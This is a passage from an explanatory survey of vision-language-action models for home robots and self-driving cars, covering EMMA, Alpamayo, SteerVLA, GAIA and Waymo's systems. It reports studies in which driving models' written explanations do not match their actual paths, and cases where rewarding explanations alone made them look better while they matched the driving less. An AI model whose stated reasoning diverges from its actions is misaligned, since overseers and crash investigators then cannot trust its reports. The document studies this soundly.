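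The choice of pretrained network also affects which changes a robot can handle. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied one training method to two networks, Ovis-U1 and the video generator Wan, and compared each with a baseline on 1,506 altered tasks. With Ovis-U1, the method solved 71 tasks with a changed camera angle that the baseline failed, and failed 9 that the baseline solved. With Wan, it made almost no net gain on camera angle changes (31 against 28) but improved clearly when the arm's starting state changed (45 against 10).

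### Tidying up in strangers' homes

Chollet's example of broad generalization was a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence came fairly close with other chores. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in three real homes that were not in the model's training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Each job took about two to five minutes. In other demonstrations, the robot spent 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a kitchen or bedroom.

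π0.5 starts from a VLM and works in two stages. Given a general instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the pillow". Then it produces the movements for that step, using a relative of the diffusion process in image generators. Fifty times a second, the model sends new target positions to the arms and lifting torso, and new target speeds to the wheels. There is no separate planning program and no collision detection.

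The robot's scores in these homes were similar to its scores in the mock rooms where the team did most of its testing. The scoring gave credit for partial success, so placing half the dishes in the sink counted as about 50%, and there were only ten attempts per task. These results are good evidence that the robot can work in an unfamiliar home, but they can't show how often it would break something in a year. The robot sometimes failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm could block its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

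Black and colleagues also tested which training data had helped by removing parts of it. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to the robot's performance on complete chores in the mock rooms, but it made the robot worse at choosing the next step and at following instructions about kinds of object it had never handled. Leaving out data from other robots, either in other homes or in laboratories, made it significantly worse at the chores. As with RT-2, web data helped the robot identify things and decide what to do with them, while it learned how to carry out those actions from robot data.

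General knowledge was also a poor substitute for experience in planning. The team gave the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and a list of common steps, then had it choose the steps for π0.5 to carry out. This did worse than every other arrangement they tried. GPT-4 is now an old model, so a current one might do better.

The model could tidy a stranger's bedroom but failed badly when Zhou and colleagues moved a bottle, probably because the two versions differed in their last stage of training. The home robot had practised in about 100 different homes, where nothing was ever in quite the same place. The LIBERO version had finished its training on nearly identical scenes, and it could get a good score by memorising them.

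### The shortage of robot data

The VLMs behind RT-2 had learned from about a billion image-text pairs, selected from ten billion. Brohan and colleagues thought robot data was unlikely to reach that scale soon. People don't upload recordings of the forces their fingers apply during housework, so companies have to record nearly every example themselves, usually with a person operating the robot. π0.5's training included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework. Waymo's scaling study used about 447,000 hours of driving, more than a thousand times as much, and data was still the limit.

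Black and colleagues, including RT-2 contributors Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, agreed that collecting recordings by brute force could not cover a task as varied as cleaning a kitchen. But they did not think the robot needed to see everything first-hand. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of π0.5's examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework. These included table-mounted arms, which are lighter and easier to move between homes, and the web.

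Another source of training data was the robot's own work. People told a partly trained robot what to do next, one step at a time, and the team used these sessions to teach it to choose steps for itself. The sessions supplied only about 11% of the examples for choosing steps, but the robot did significantly worse without them. As in DAgger, the advice covered situations that the robot had got itself into.

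An experiment on variety provides the strongest evidence that the shortage might be manageable. The team trained versions of the model on housework from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of different examples each time. Performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test rooms. More hours in the same kitchen would not have had that effect, so comparing total hours with the size of the web overstates how much robot data is missing.

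That result also depended on the other data. A model trained only on the housework from all 104 locations, without data from the other robots or the web, did much worse, as did one trained only on housework in the test rooms. The tests covered only a few chores, and the robot could try again after a mistake such as dropping a sock. Robots still needed new recordings to learn new movements, though Brohan and colleagues suggested that videos of people might eventually supply some of them.

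## Vision-language models as drivers, 2024 to 2026

Web pretraining mainly helped robot arms recognise objects and choose what to do with them, and helped much less with the movements. Driving systems could benefit in the same way. In *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a talk on Waymo's research, Vanhoucke showed a VLM's answer to a scene much like Marcus's overturned trailer. A car had flipped onto its roof and was blocking a tram line. The VLM identified the accident and the emergency crew, and advised the driver to slow down a lot, follow any instructions from the crew, be ready to stop and consider another route.

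The VLM recognised an odd scene and suggested a sensible response. This one good answer is no evidence that it can drive, because driving also requires turning such a response into an exact path several times a second and being right nearly every time.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides attempts to connect VLMs to cars into two groups. In the first, a single model produces the path from the images. In the second, a slow VLM guides a faster planner.

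### One frame through EMMA

EMMA, a Waymo research system separate from the software in the company's taxis, uses a single model. To build it, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemini on recorded driving. Their paper, *EMMA*, includes one complete example of a question and its answer.

Cameras around the car supply the images. The rest of the input is a text prompt containing a route command ("go straight"), the car's last ten positions, and its recent speeds and accelerations. Each position is a pair of numbers giving the distance in metres forwards and sideways from where the car is now. The oldest is (−4.09, 0.01), about four metres behind. The car has sped up from about 1 to 4 metres per second. The prompt ends with a request for the car's trajectory over the next five seconds.

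EMMA writes 25 pairs of numbers, one for each fifth of a second, starting with 0.83, 0.01 and ending with 31.83, 0.22. The first step covers 0.83 metres, or about 4.2 metres per second, which is close to the car's current speed. The last step covers 1.69 metres, or about 8.5 metres per second. EMMA therefore predicts that the car will go almost straight ahead and speed up to about 30 km/h. Other software converts the points into steering and acceleration.

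EMMA writes the digits as ordinary text, using next-token prediction. MotionLM had used its own, more compact vocabulary of 169 movement tokens. Hwang and colleagues preferred plain text because it let them reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had learned in pretraining. Plain text also lets the same model do other jobs, such as listing the position, size and heading of each nearby vehicle when prompted.

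### How well EMMA plans and sees

Hwang and colleagues tested a base version of EMMA, trained on the same data as its competitors, and EMMA+, which first trained on about 203,000 hours of Waymo's internal driving data. The table gives the distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's.

| Model | Waymo benchmark, 5 seconds ahead | nuScenes, average over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
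| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | not tested | 0.35 |
| EMMA without Gemini's pretraining | not tested | 0.37 |
| EMMA | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| EMMA+ | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| EMMA+ with written reasoning | 0.54 | not tested |
| MotionLM, improved version | 0.70 | not tested |
| Wayformer, improved version | 0.63 | not tested |

On Waymo's benchmark, the base version of EMMA narrowly beat MotionLM but lost to Wayformer, another forecasting model. EMMA beat Wayformer by 13.5% only with both the internal data and written reasoning. However, the two older models had the advantage of receiving accurate positions for everything on the road, determined with the help of human labels and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. EMMA had only the camera images and the car's own motion.

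In the nuScenes column, web pretraining improved EMMA's result by 5 centimetres. Without it, EMMA did worse than Ego-MLP, the small network that has no view of the road, but with it EMMA did 3 centimetres better. These differences are small, and nuScenes mostly rewards continuing the current motion, so the scores are weak evidence about whether Gemini's knowledge improves driving.

EMMA did better at detecting objects. At the same recall (the share of real vehicles it found), EMMA+ had 16.3% higher precision (the share of its detections that were real) than earlier camera-based systems such as BEVFormer. This too was the version with extra training, on about 12 million internal detection examples. Its lead shrank with distance, perhaps because its images had a lower resolution. Training one model on planning, detection and finding lanes together improved detection by 5.5%. Planning improved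 by only 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, so there may have been no gain.

Hwang and colleagues also gave examples of EMMA in rare situations. It planned a path around a ladder on a motorway and slowed for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. These examples show that EMMA can recognise some unfamiliar things and choose a sensible manoeuvre, but the team hand-picked them, so they don't show how often it does so. The paper also includes three failures, in one of which EMMA overlooked a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to move left.

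Several limits kept EMMA out of a real car. It handled at most four frames of video, so it had little memory of what had happened a few seconds earlier. It couldn't use lidar or radar, because VLMs have no pretraining on them, and this weakened its sense of depth. It was also slow. Even a faster version, which left out the written reasoning and wrote shorter paths, produced only three plans a second. Finally, all of EMMA's results are open-loop, because a closed-loop test would have needed a simulator that generates realistic camera images for wherever the car goes, which takes much more computation than simulating positions on a map.

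### Whether written reasoning helps

Chatbots answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first, a method called chain-of-thought. Hwang and colleagues had EMMA write four things along with its path: a description of the scene, the positions of the most important road users, what they were doing, and a driving decision such as "Keep speed, then brake." Software produced all the training examples for this text. Existing perception models picked out the important road users, Gemini described them, and a simple program worked out the decision from how the human driver's speed changed over the next three seconds.

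| Written along with the path | Improvement in planning |
|---|---|
| Scene description only | 0.0% |
| Important road users only | 1.5% |
| Driving decision only | 3.0% |
| Road users and decision | 5.7% |
| Road users, their behaviour and decision | 6.7% |

EMMA drives better when it also writes out its reasoning, but the team found no significant difference between writing the reasoning before the path and writing it after. A model that predicts one token at a time can't use text it hasn't written yet, so if the path is just as good when it comes first, most of the benefit must come from training. Learning to name the important road users and the decision probably taught the network which parts of the scene matter. If so, a car could get the benefit without spending time on the text.

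The driving decision helped most, and it is also the part closest to the path that EMMA was supposed to predict. The program derived the decision from that path, so learning to write "brake" is partly learning to predict a coarse version of it.

### Building better reasons

NVIDIA's researchers thought poor training text was part of the problem. *Alpamayo-R1* lists three faults in earlier collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were vague, telling the car to be cautious without naming an action. Some gave irrelevant reasons, such as sunny weather. Others mentioned events that had not happened yet, because the person or program writing the explanation had watched the whole video.

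NVIDIA's labelling procedure tries to prevent all three:

1. Software selects 20-second clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, and marks a moment shortly before it, usually half a second.
2. The labeller watches only the two seconds before that moment and notes anything that could affect the decision, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.
3. The labeller then watches the next six seconds and picks the decision from a fixed list, with at most one choice for speed (7 options, such as yielding) and one for steering (8 options, such as changing lanes).
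4. The labeller writes a short explanation that links the decision to causes noted in the second step.

People labeled about a tenth of the 700,000 video segments, and VLMs such as GPT-5 labeled the rest. To check the labels, the team turned each into a series of true-or-false questions for GPT-5. Its answers agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The new explanations scored more than twice as high as free-form ones for linking causes to decisions.

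### Tying reasons to actions

A model that learns from these explanations can write a good one and still drive differently. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens those that score well. For each scene, the model produces a group of answers, each with an explanation and a path. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average,

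Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

and training makes answers with a higher advantage more likely. If four answers earn 2, 3, 3 and 4 points, their advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1.

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference label. A simple program converts the path into actions such as "steer left" and awards one point only if both the speed and the steering match the explanation. The third part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. The team added the parts one at a time to a version with half a billion parameters.

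| Training | Distance from human path | Explanation grade | Explanation matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| + reward for explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| + reward for matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanations made them much better, but they matched the planned path less often, and the planned paths moved slightly further from the human driver's. A developer who read only the explanations would have thought the model was interpreting the road better. Close encounters fell most when the team rewarded safety directly.

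### A path in a tenth of a second

EMMA writes its path digit by digit, which is slow. Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation as text and passes the path to a smaller network that works more like an image generator. The path takes the form of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, a tenth of a second apart. In training, the team mixes a real sequence a with random noise ε,

aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε,

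and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real sequence, a − ε. To drive, it starts from pure noise (t = 0) and takes five steps in the direction it predicts, each covering a fifth of the way.

Ordinary physics then turns the result into a path. Suppose a car is going 10 metres per second, and the first pair is a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a bend with a 50-metre radius). A tenth of a second later, the car's speed is 10 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.8 metres per second, and its heading has turned by about 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02 radians, or just over one degree. Unlike a path written as a list of coordinates, a path calculated this way can't jump sideways.

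The whole calculation took 99 milliseconds on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell graphics processor. Processing the images and other inputs took about 20 milliseconds, writing 40 tokens of explanation took 70, and producing the path took 9. Writing the path as 127 separate tokens would have taken 222 milliseconds on its own. A 40-token explanation leaves little room for the long reasoning that helps chatbots with hard problems.

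Diffusion, the image generator's method, also carried over better than the chatbot's method for the last step from decision to movement. Compared with a version that wrote the path as a few compact tokens, the diffusion-style output increased the distance in simulation between close encounters that were the car's fault from 0.59 to 1.27 km. It also raised the share of paths with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%. Simchowitz and colleagues likewise found that diffusion handles continuous actions better than ordinary imitation does.

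### What reasoning added to Alpamayo-R1

In its open-loop tests, *Alpamayo-R1* compares versions that learned to produce only a path, a path with a named action, or a path with a full explanation. Each model proposed six paths, and only the one closest to the human driver's counted. With half a billion parameters and a known route, the errors were:

| Output | Ordinary scenes | Difficult scenes |
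|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.83 m | 0.99 m |
| Path and named action | 0.82 m | 0.93 m |
| Path and explanation | 0.79 m | 0.87 m |

The explanation reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and 12% in difficult ones, where one would expect reasoning to matter more. Naming the action alone gave about half the gain in difficult scenes. Scoring only the best of six paths understates every model's error, because a car has to commit to one path before anyone knows which is best. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the single most likely path was about 2 metres off.

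The simulated tests used 75 difficult 20-second scenes rebuilt from real recordings. The model with explanations left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction. The margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The average distance between incidents of either kind rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When only close encounters that were the car's own fault were counted, the distance was almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.87 km.

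The simulator also limits these results. Other road users replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. The team also excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the generated images became unreliable there, so some of the car's worst mistakes may not have counted. There is fairly good evidence that explanations help a car stay on the road, but hardly any that they help it avoid hitting people.

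NVIDIA also put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention. This shows that the model can run in real time and handle ordinary junctions. The paper gives no mileage, so we can't tell from the test how often the model would fail.

### Cars that ignore their own reasons

Independent tests in 2026 checked whether these models drive as their written explanations say they will. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) examined scenes in which a model's explanation said it would move left or right. Alpamayo-R1's path ended on the stated side in 59 of 121 scenes, and the path of its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, did so in 71 of 155. Both results are slightly below chance. Another model, AutoVLA, followed its stated direction far more reliably, so not all driving VLMs have this fault.

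The test measured where the path ended, so it may have missed a car that swerved left around an obstacle and then returned to its lane. That could explain some of the mismatches, but *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found a similar disconnect between explanation and path using a different method. The researchers replaced a model's explanation with contradictory ones that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. As long as the model still had the camera images or the car's recent motion, its path hardly changed. The explanation had no measurable effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path under any condition. It had a slight effect on a second model, OpenREAD, once the images were removed.

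The evidence is mixed. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents VLADriveBench, a study that also altered models' reasoning and had them drive in CARLA, a widely used simulator. It found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, while that of another model, ORION, did not. VLADriveBench compared stated and actual changes in speed, so the results might differ because the text affects braking more than steering. But *CausalDriveBench* included emergency braking and still found no effect, so the disagreement is unresolved.

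A model may ignore its own explanation because the network that produces the path can also use the images and recent motion. If those are enough to predict what the human driver did, training does little to make the network use the text. The robot that fetched alphabet soup regardless of the instruction had probably learned the same shortcut. Such a shortcut would also explain why the order of text and path hardly mattered for EMMA. An explanation can therefore improve a model during training without being the reason for what the car does, and engineers investigating a crash could be misled if they assumed it was.

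### Whether the models look at the road

A driving VLM can also describe what a road usually looks like instead of what is in front of it. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 approached a row of construction barriers, mentioned a red car ahead and smooth traffic, and called the situation straightforward. After reinforcement learning, its explanation mentioned the barriers and a move to the right to avoid them. The paper notes that training a model to predict the next token doesn't ensure that its text matches the image.

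One way to test this is to ask the model to draw boxes around objects. NVIDIA did so with Alpamayo 2 Super, a later model, and compared its boxes with reference labels. The score is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.71, while Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose VLM of similar size, scored 0.17. This suggests that training on driving data greatly improves a model's ability to locate what it is talking about. The test was internal to NVIDIA and measured the model's answers, not its driving.

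A model's planned path might still not depend on the objects it can point to. In *CausalDriveBench*, paths stayed nearly the same as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. A model might mainly be continuing the car's current motion, as VAD did when Li and colleagues gave it blank images. Such a model would do well on most roads but fail when something unexpected required a change.

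### A larger model that drives about as well

NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 at the CES trade show in 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. Alpamayo 1.5 followed in March and accepts navigation instructions, questions from users and different numbers of cameras, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026).

Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August, was a bigger change. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) describes a model with a 32-billion-parameter VLM and a 2-billion-parameter path generator, about three times the size of earlier models. It can use up to seven cameras covering all directions, whereas experiments with Alpamayo-R1 mostly used two forward-facing cameras. It can also name its planned manoeuvre, answer questions about a scene and write explanations for training other models.

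| Test | Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|
| Path error on 1,434 difficult samples (lower is better) | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Reasoning about rare situations | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| LingoQA, questions about driving scenes | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| Simulated driving in 913 scenes | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The new model answers questions better, but its paths are only half a centimetre closer to the human driver's. Its lead in simulated driving is about as large as the margin of error. On the reasoning test, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, higher than either driving model. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found in *VLM4VLA* that a VLM's general ability was a poor guide to how well it controlled a robot arm. By 2026, the best VLMs probably understood difficult road scenes better than the driving models did, but developers had not found a way to turn that understanding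 into equally good paths.

Alpamayo 2 Super is too large for most cars' computers. NVIDIA recommends it mainly as a teacher model from which developers can distil smaller ones.

### Tests made of rare situations

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) is a public dataset of rare driving situations, those that occur less than 0.03% of the time. It contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in all. Models are scored using human raters' judgements of which trajectories are good, so a model needn't lose points just for choosing a different path from the recorded driver's, as IDM did on nuPlan. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition on this dataset. Poutine is a VLM that writes out its reasoning and was further trained with reinforcement learning.

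The win is evidence that VLMs can choose sensible manoeuvres in unusual scenes, but it doesn't show how reliable they are, because the test is still open-loop and the situations are not rare enough. If 0.03% refers to driving time, an 11-second event of this kind could come up once every ten hours of driving. Koopman's example of a dangerous surprise came up once every million miles. Collecting 12 hours of situations that rare would be practically impossible, even for Waymo.

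Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Microsoft tested *SteerVLA* in closed loop (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It splits the driver into two models of about a billion parameters each. The first analyzes the road and what other vehicles are doing, then writes a detailed instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously and move slightly left around a construction site. The second turns the instruction and the camera image into a path. It never receives the route command, so it has to get the route from the instruction. Alpamayo didn't use its text this way.

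To teach the models this language, the team had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrite plain labels to describe the car's actual motion. The label "continuing straight" might become a sentence about accelerating normally, then holding speed while drifting slightly right.

Gao and colleagues tested SteerVLA on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, which run in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other violations. SteerVLA scored 90.7, while SimLingo, the best earlier system in the comparison, scored 85.9. Splitting the driver in two accounted for 2.9 points of the difference, and the more detailed language accounted for the other 1.9. SteerVLA still failed on about 26% of the routes.

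The team also picked out 80 routes with 11 kinds of rare event:

| Event | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident ahead | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Blocked junction | 5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| Emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Illegally parked vehicle | 10 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Another car runs a red light | 5 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Car door opens | 5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
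| Cyclist at the roadside | 10 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Loss of grip | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Sudden hard braking | 5 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Average | 80 | 83.9 | 91.9 |

Almost all of the eight-point gain came from the first three rows, in which something blocks the way and the car must decide how and when to get past. SteerVLA did no better when a pedestrian stepped out or another car ran a red light, where the right response is obvious and the difficulty is reacting in time. With only five or ten routes per event, the result in any single row could change if the test were repeated, but the overall pattern makes sense because language helps most with choosing a manoeuvre.

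These events are rare on real roads but standard in a public benchmark, so the results don't show how SteerVLA would respond to something its designers had never thought of. Its only test on real driving data was an open-loop test on nuScenes, where its average error of 0.40 metres was similar to that of earlier systems.

SteerVLA in its present form is also far too slow for a real car. Each decision took 2.51 seconds on one graphics processor, during which the simulator was paused. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 35 metres in that time. Gao and colleagues had not tried to speed it up, and Alpamayo-R1 shows that much faster designs are possible.

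SteerVLA failed for two main reasons. Its only camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see an ambulance coming up from behind. It also recovered badly from its own mistakes, such as changing lanes too early. The likely cause is a shortage of recovery examples in its training data, a problem Pomerleau also had with ALVINN, and knowledge of language doesn't make up for it.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduced AlpaGym, a system for closed-loop reinforcement learning in which simulated road users react to the car. A model trained this way has to deal with the results of its own errors. This practice might help it drive on real roads if the simulation is realistic enough.

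## Generated worlds, safety checks and the dispute over end-to-end driving, 2023 to 2026

In a closed-loop test, a model that drives by camera needs new images wherever it steers the car. Simulators that reconstruct a recorded street can supply these only near the recorded path, which limited NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1. World models that generate video are another source, and driving systems can also train inside them.

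### Driving video as next-token prediction

The London company Wayve built one of the first large world models for driving. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer with 6.5 billion parameters, trained on 4,700 hours of London driving in much the same way as a chatbot.

A separate network first compresses each video frame into an 18 by 32 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each step of the sequence has 610 tokens: 576 for the image, 32 for text, and one each for the car's speed and the curvature of its path. At 6.25 steps a second, about four seconds of driving takes 26 steps, or 15,860 tokens. MotionLM used only 16 tokens to forecast one road user's motion for eight seconds, because its tokens did not encode what anything looked like.

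To determine what happens in a video, the model generates image tokens one at a time, each depending on everything before it, as a chatbot does with text. A diffusion network, the method behind image generators, then turns the tokens into sharp pictures and fills in extra frames.

GAIA-1 also had two problems that chatbots have. The video got stuck in a loop when the model always picked the most likely token. When it could pick any token, it sometimes picked a very unlikely one, which led to a situation unlike its training data. Hu and colleagues therefore had it choose among the 50 most likely tokens.

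Text influences the video through a calculation called classifier-free guidance. For each new token, the model scores the options twice, with and without the text, and combines the scores:

final score = (1 + t) × score with text − t × score without text.

Suppose a token that shows a red light scores 2 with the text "red traffic light" and 1 without it. If t is 3, the final score is 4 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 5, so the model becomes much more likely to choose it. A higher t makes the video follow the text more closely but makes the results less varied.

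In GAIA-1's most useful demonstration for driving, the team forced the simulated car to steer out of its lane. The human drivers in the training data had never done this, yet the view shifted with the right geometry, and in one example an oncoming car moved aside. ALVINN's shifted images did not include any response from other traffic.

GAIA-1's prediction error followed a scaling curve like a language model's. The team predicted the final error accurately from smaller models trained with less than a twentieth of the computation. But each second of video required 3,600 image tokens, and the model could not generate them in real time. *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) noted that users could control the scene only through text and the car's actions, so they could not put a particular van in a particular place.

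### Ordering a rare event

In the US, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles, and only 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A fleet with that record would hit a tree about once every

535,000 / 0.00064 ≈ 836 million miles.

Engineers who want to test such an event many times have to create it.

*GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave Wayve's engineers much finer control. The model has 8.4 billion parameters and learned from about 25 million two-second clips recorded in Britain, the United States and Germany. It generates up to five matching camera views at once. It now removes noise from the whole clip instead of predicting one token after another, using the same mixing formula that Alpamayo-R1 uses for its paths.

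To order a car that pulls out at a junction on a rainy night, an engineer would proceed roughly like this:

1. Set the labels for the scene, such as the country, weather, time of day, speed limit, number of lanes and type of junction.
2. Set the test car's speed and curvature at each moment. In a closed-loop test, the driving model would supply these.
3. Draw a three-dimensional box for the other car at each moment, which fixes its position, size and direction.
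4. Let GAIA-2 start from random noise in every camera view and remove it in 50 steps, with strong guidance around the box.
5. Continue from the end of that clip if the scene needs to last longer.

The engineer can leave most of this blank. During training, the team randomly withheld each kind of information 80% of the time, so the model learned to fill in whatever was missing. When it received only the speeds of a car slowing to a stop, it generated a London taxi for the car to stop behind. The model can also edit a real recording by adding noise to part of it, then removing the noise guided by different labels. This turns a sunny drive into the same drive in snow or at night.

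Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data as its predecessor, and that Wayve designed it mainly for testing. It can, for example, show a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it.

### The Waymo World Model

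Wayve's models learned only from driving. The Waymo World Model, a simulator that Waymo introduced in February 2026, also draws on general video. Waymo's engineers adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive scenes, which had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator can show things that no Waymo car has recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

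Engineers can control the simulation through the car's actions, the scene layout or a written description. They can take a real drive in which the car gave way, simulate the car going ahead instead, and see whether that would have been safe. They can also move other road users, change the traffic lights or alter the road.

Waymo's cars use lidar as well as cameras, but ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to generate laser measurements that match its pictures. The same training lets engineers convert dashcam footage from, say, Norway into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there. Waymo considers this the most realistic kind of simulation, because real footage determines the scene.

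Here, unlike in EMMA or RT-2, web knowledge supplies unusual situations for the driving system to practise on. The driving system can practise on a scene with an elephant in it without being able to identify the animal.

### Where generated tests can mislead

Once somebody has thought of a hazard, such as an elephant in the road, a generator makes it easy to test a thousand versions of it. It helps much less with hazards that nobody has imagined. Engineers could run it at random and wait for surprises. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, a perfectly faithful simulator would produce about 18% of the kinds in 20 billion miles. But a real generator can't reproduce the right frequencies for events that are missing from its data.

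Realism is also least certain where data is scarce. When Russell and colleagues made the GAIA-2 car veer into oncoming traffic, the approaching vehicle swerved out of the way. A real driver might have swerved, braked or frozen. Recordings of normal driving contain few such encounters, so they give the model little evidence about how often each reaction happens. A car that practised in this world might learn that other drivers will get out of its way. Similarly, Waymo's lidar data for an elephant is an extrapolation from other objects.

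Guidance may add to the problem. Hu and colleagues had found that it reduces variety, and Russell and colleagues used it mainly for rare and difficult scenes. Those scenes may therefore get the least variety, even though they most need varied tests.

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a worse failure. Suppose a world model understates how easily cars skid in rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast on wet roads, and will still score well if the developer tests it in the same world model. The video can look perfect despite the error. The brief concludes that no existing benchmark is good enough to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use.

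GAIA-2's published measurements cover how realistic the video looks, how smoothly things move, and how well the road users fit the boxes. None compares a driving system's failures in the simulator with its failures on the road. Wayve reports that GAIA-3's results closely match real driving in early studies, and that the share of generated tests it has to reject has fallen fivefold. Without the original rejection rate, readers can't tell how many bad tests remain. Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on an independent validation method in a project funded by the British government.

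It is also unclear how much driving improves when generated video looks more realistic. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether photorealistic video leads to better planning or just provides extra training data.

### The system in Waymo's taxis

A simulator is only one part of the Waymo Foundation Model, the system Waymo described in December 2025. In one of Waymo's examples of how the parts work together, a vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lane beside it is clear.

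A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data to quickly locate everything around the car. A slower vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Gemini, recognises the fire and signals that the car should turn around or take another route, even though positions alone would suggest it could drive past. A network called the world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

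The encoder passes on a readable list of objects and their properties, along with an embedding, which is a set of numbers whose meaning the network learned during training. Engineers used to choose what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's speed and whether its indicator was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that no such list contains everything a good driver needs (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Understanding AI).

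These large models are too slow to run in a car and too expensive for simulating hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo therefore adapts the foundation model into three teacher models, one to drive, one to simulate and one to judge driving, and distils each into a smaller student model. The judge, called the Critic, looks for bad driving in simulation and in records from the road, and grades driving on safety, compliance with traffic law and comfort.

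The parts have different origins:

| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Driving VLM | Gemini, with further training on driving |
| World decoder | A generative model, trained on driving |
| Simulated camera images | Video generation, including Genie 3 |
| Teachers and students | Distillation, as with language models |
| Sensor fusion encoder | Added because VLMs are too slow and judge positions poorly |
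| Readable list of objects and road features | Added so that engineers can check the parts separately |
| Validation layer | Added because a large network's decisions are hard to verify |

Waymo trains the driving model in two loops. In the first, the model drives in simulation, and reinforcement learning rewards or penalises what it does. In the second, the Critic flags a poor decision by a driverless car on real roads, software generates a better alternative, and the model trains on it. Waymo then tests the new version in simulation and releases it only if it passes the company's safety process.

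The second loop resembles DAgger, except that Waymo generates most corrections automatically instead of asking a human expert. This works at a much larger scale but makes the quality of the judge more important.

Waymo has published no figures on how often the VLM changes what a car does, so outsiders can't tell how much Gemini's knowledge contributes to safety. The VLM's inclusion shows that Waymo found a use for a web-trained model in a commercial car, though not as the sole driver.

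### How independent the checks are

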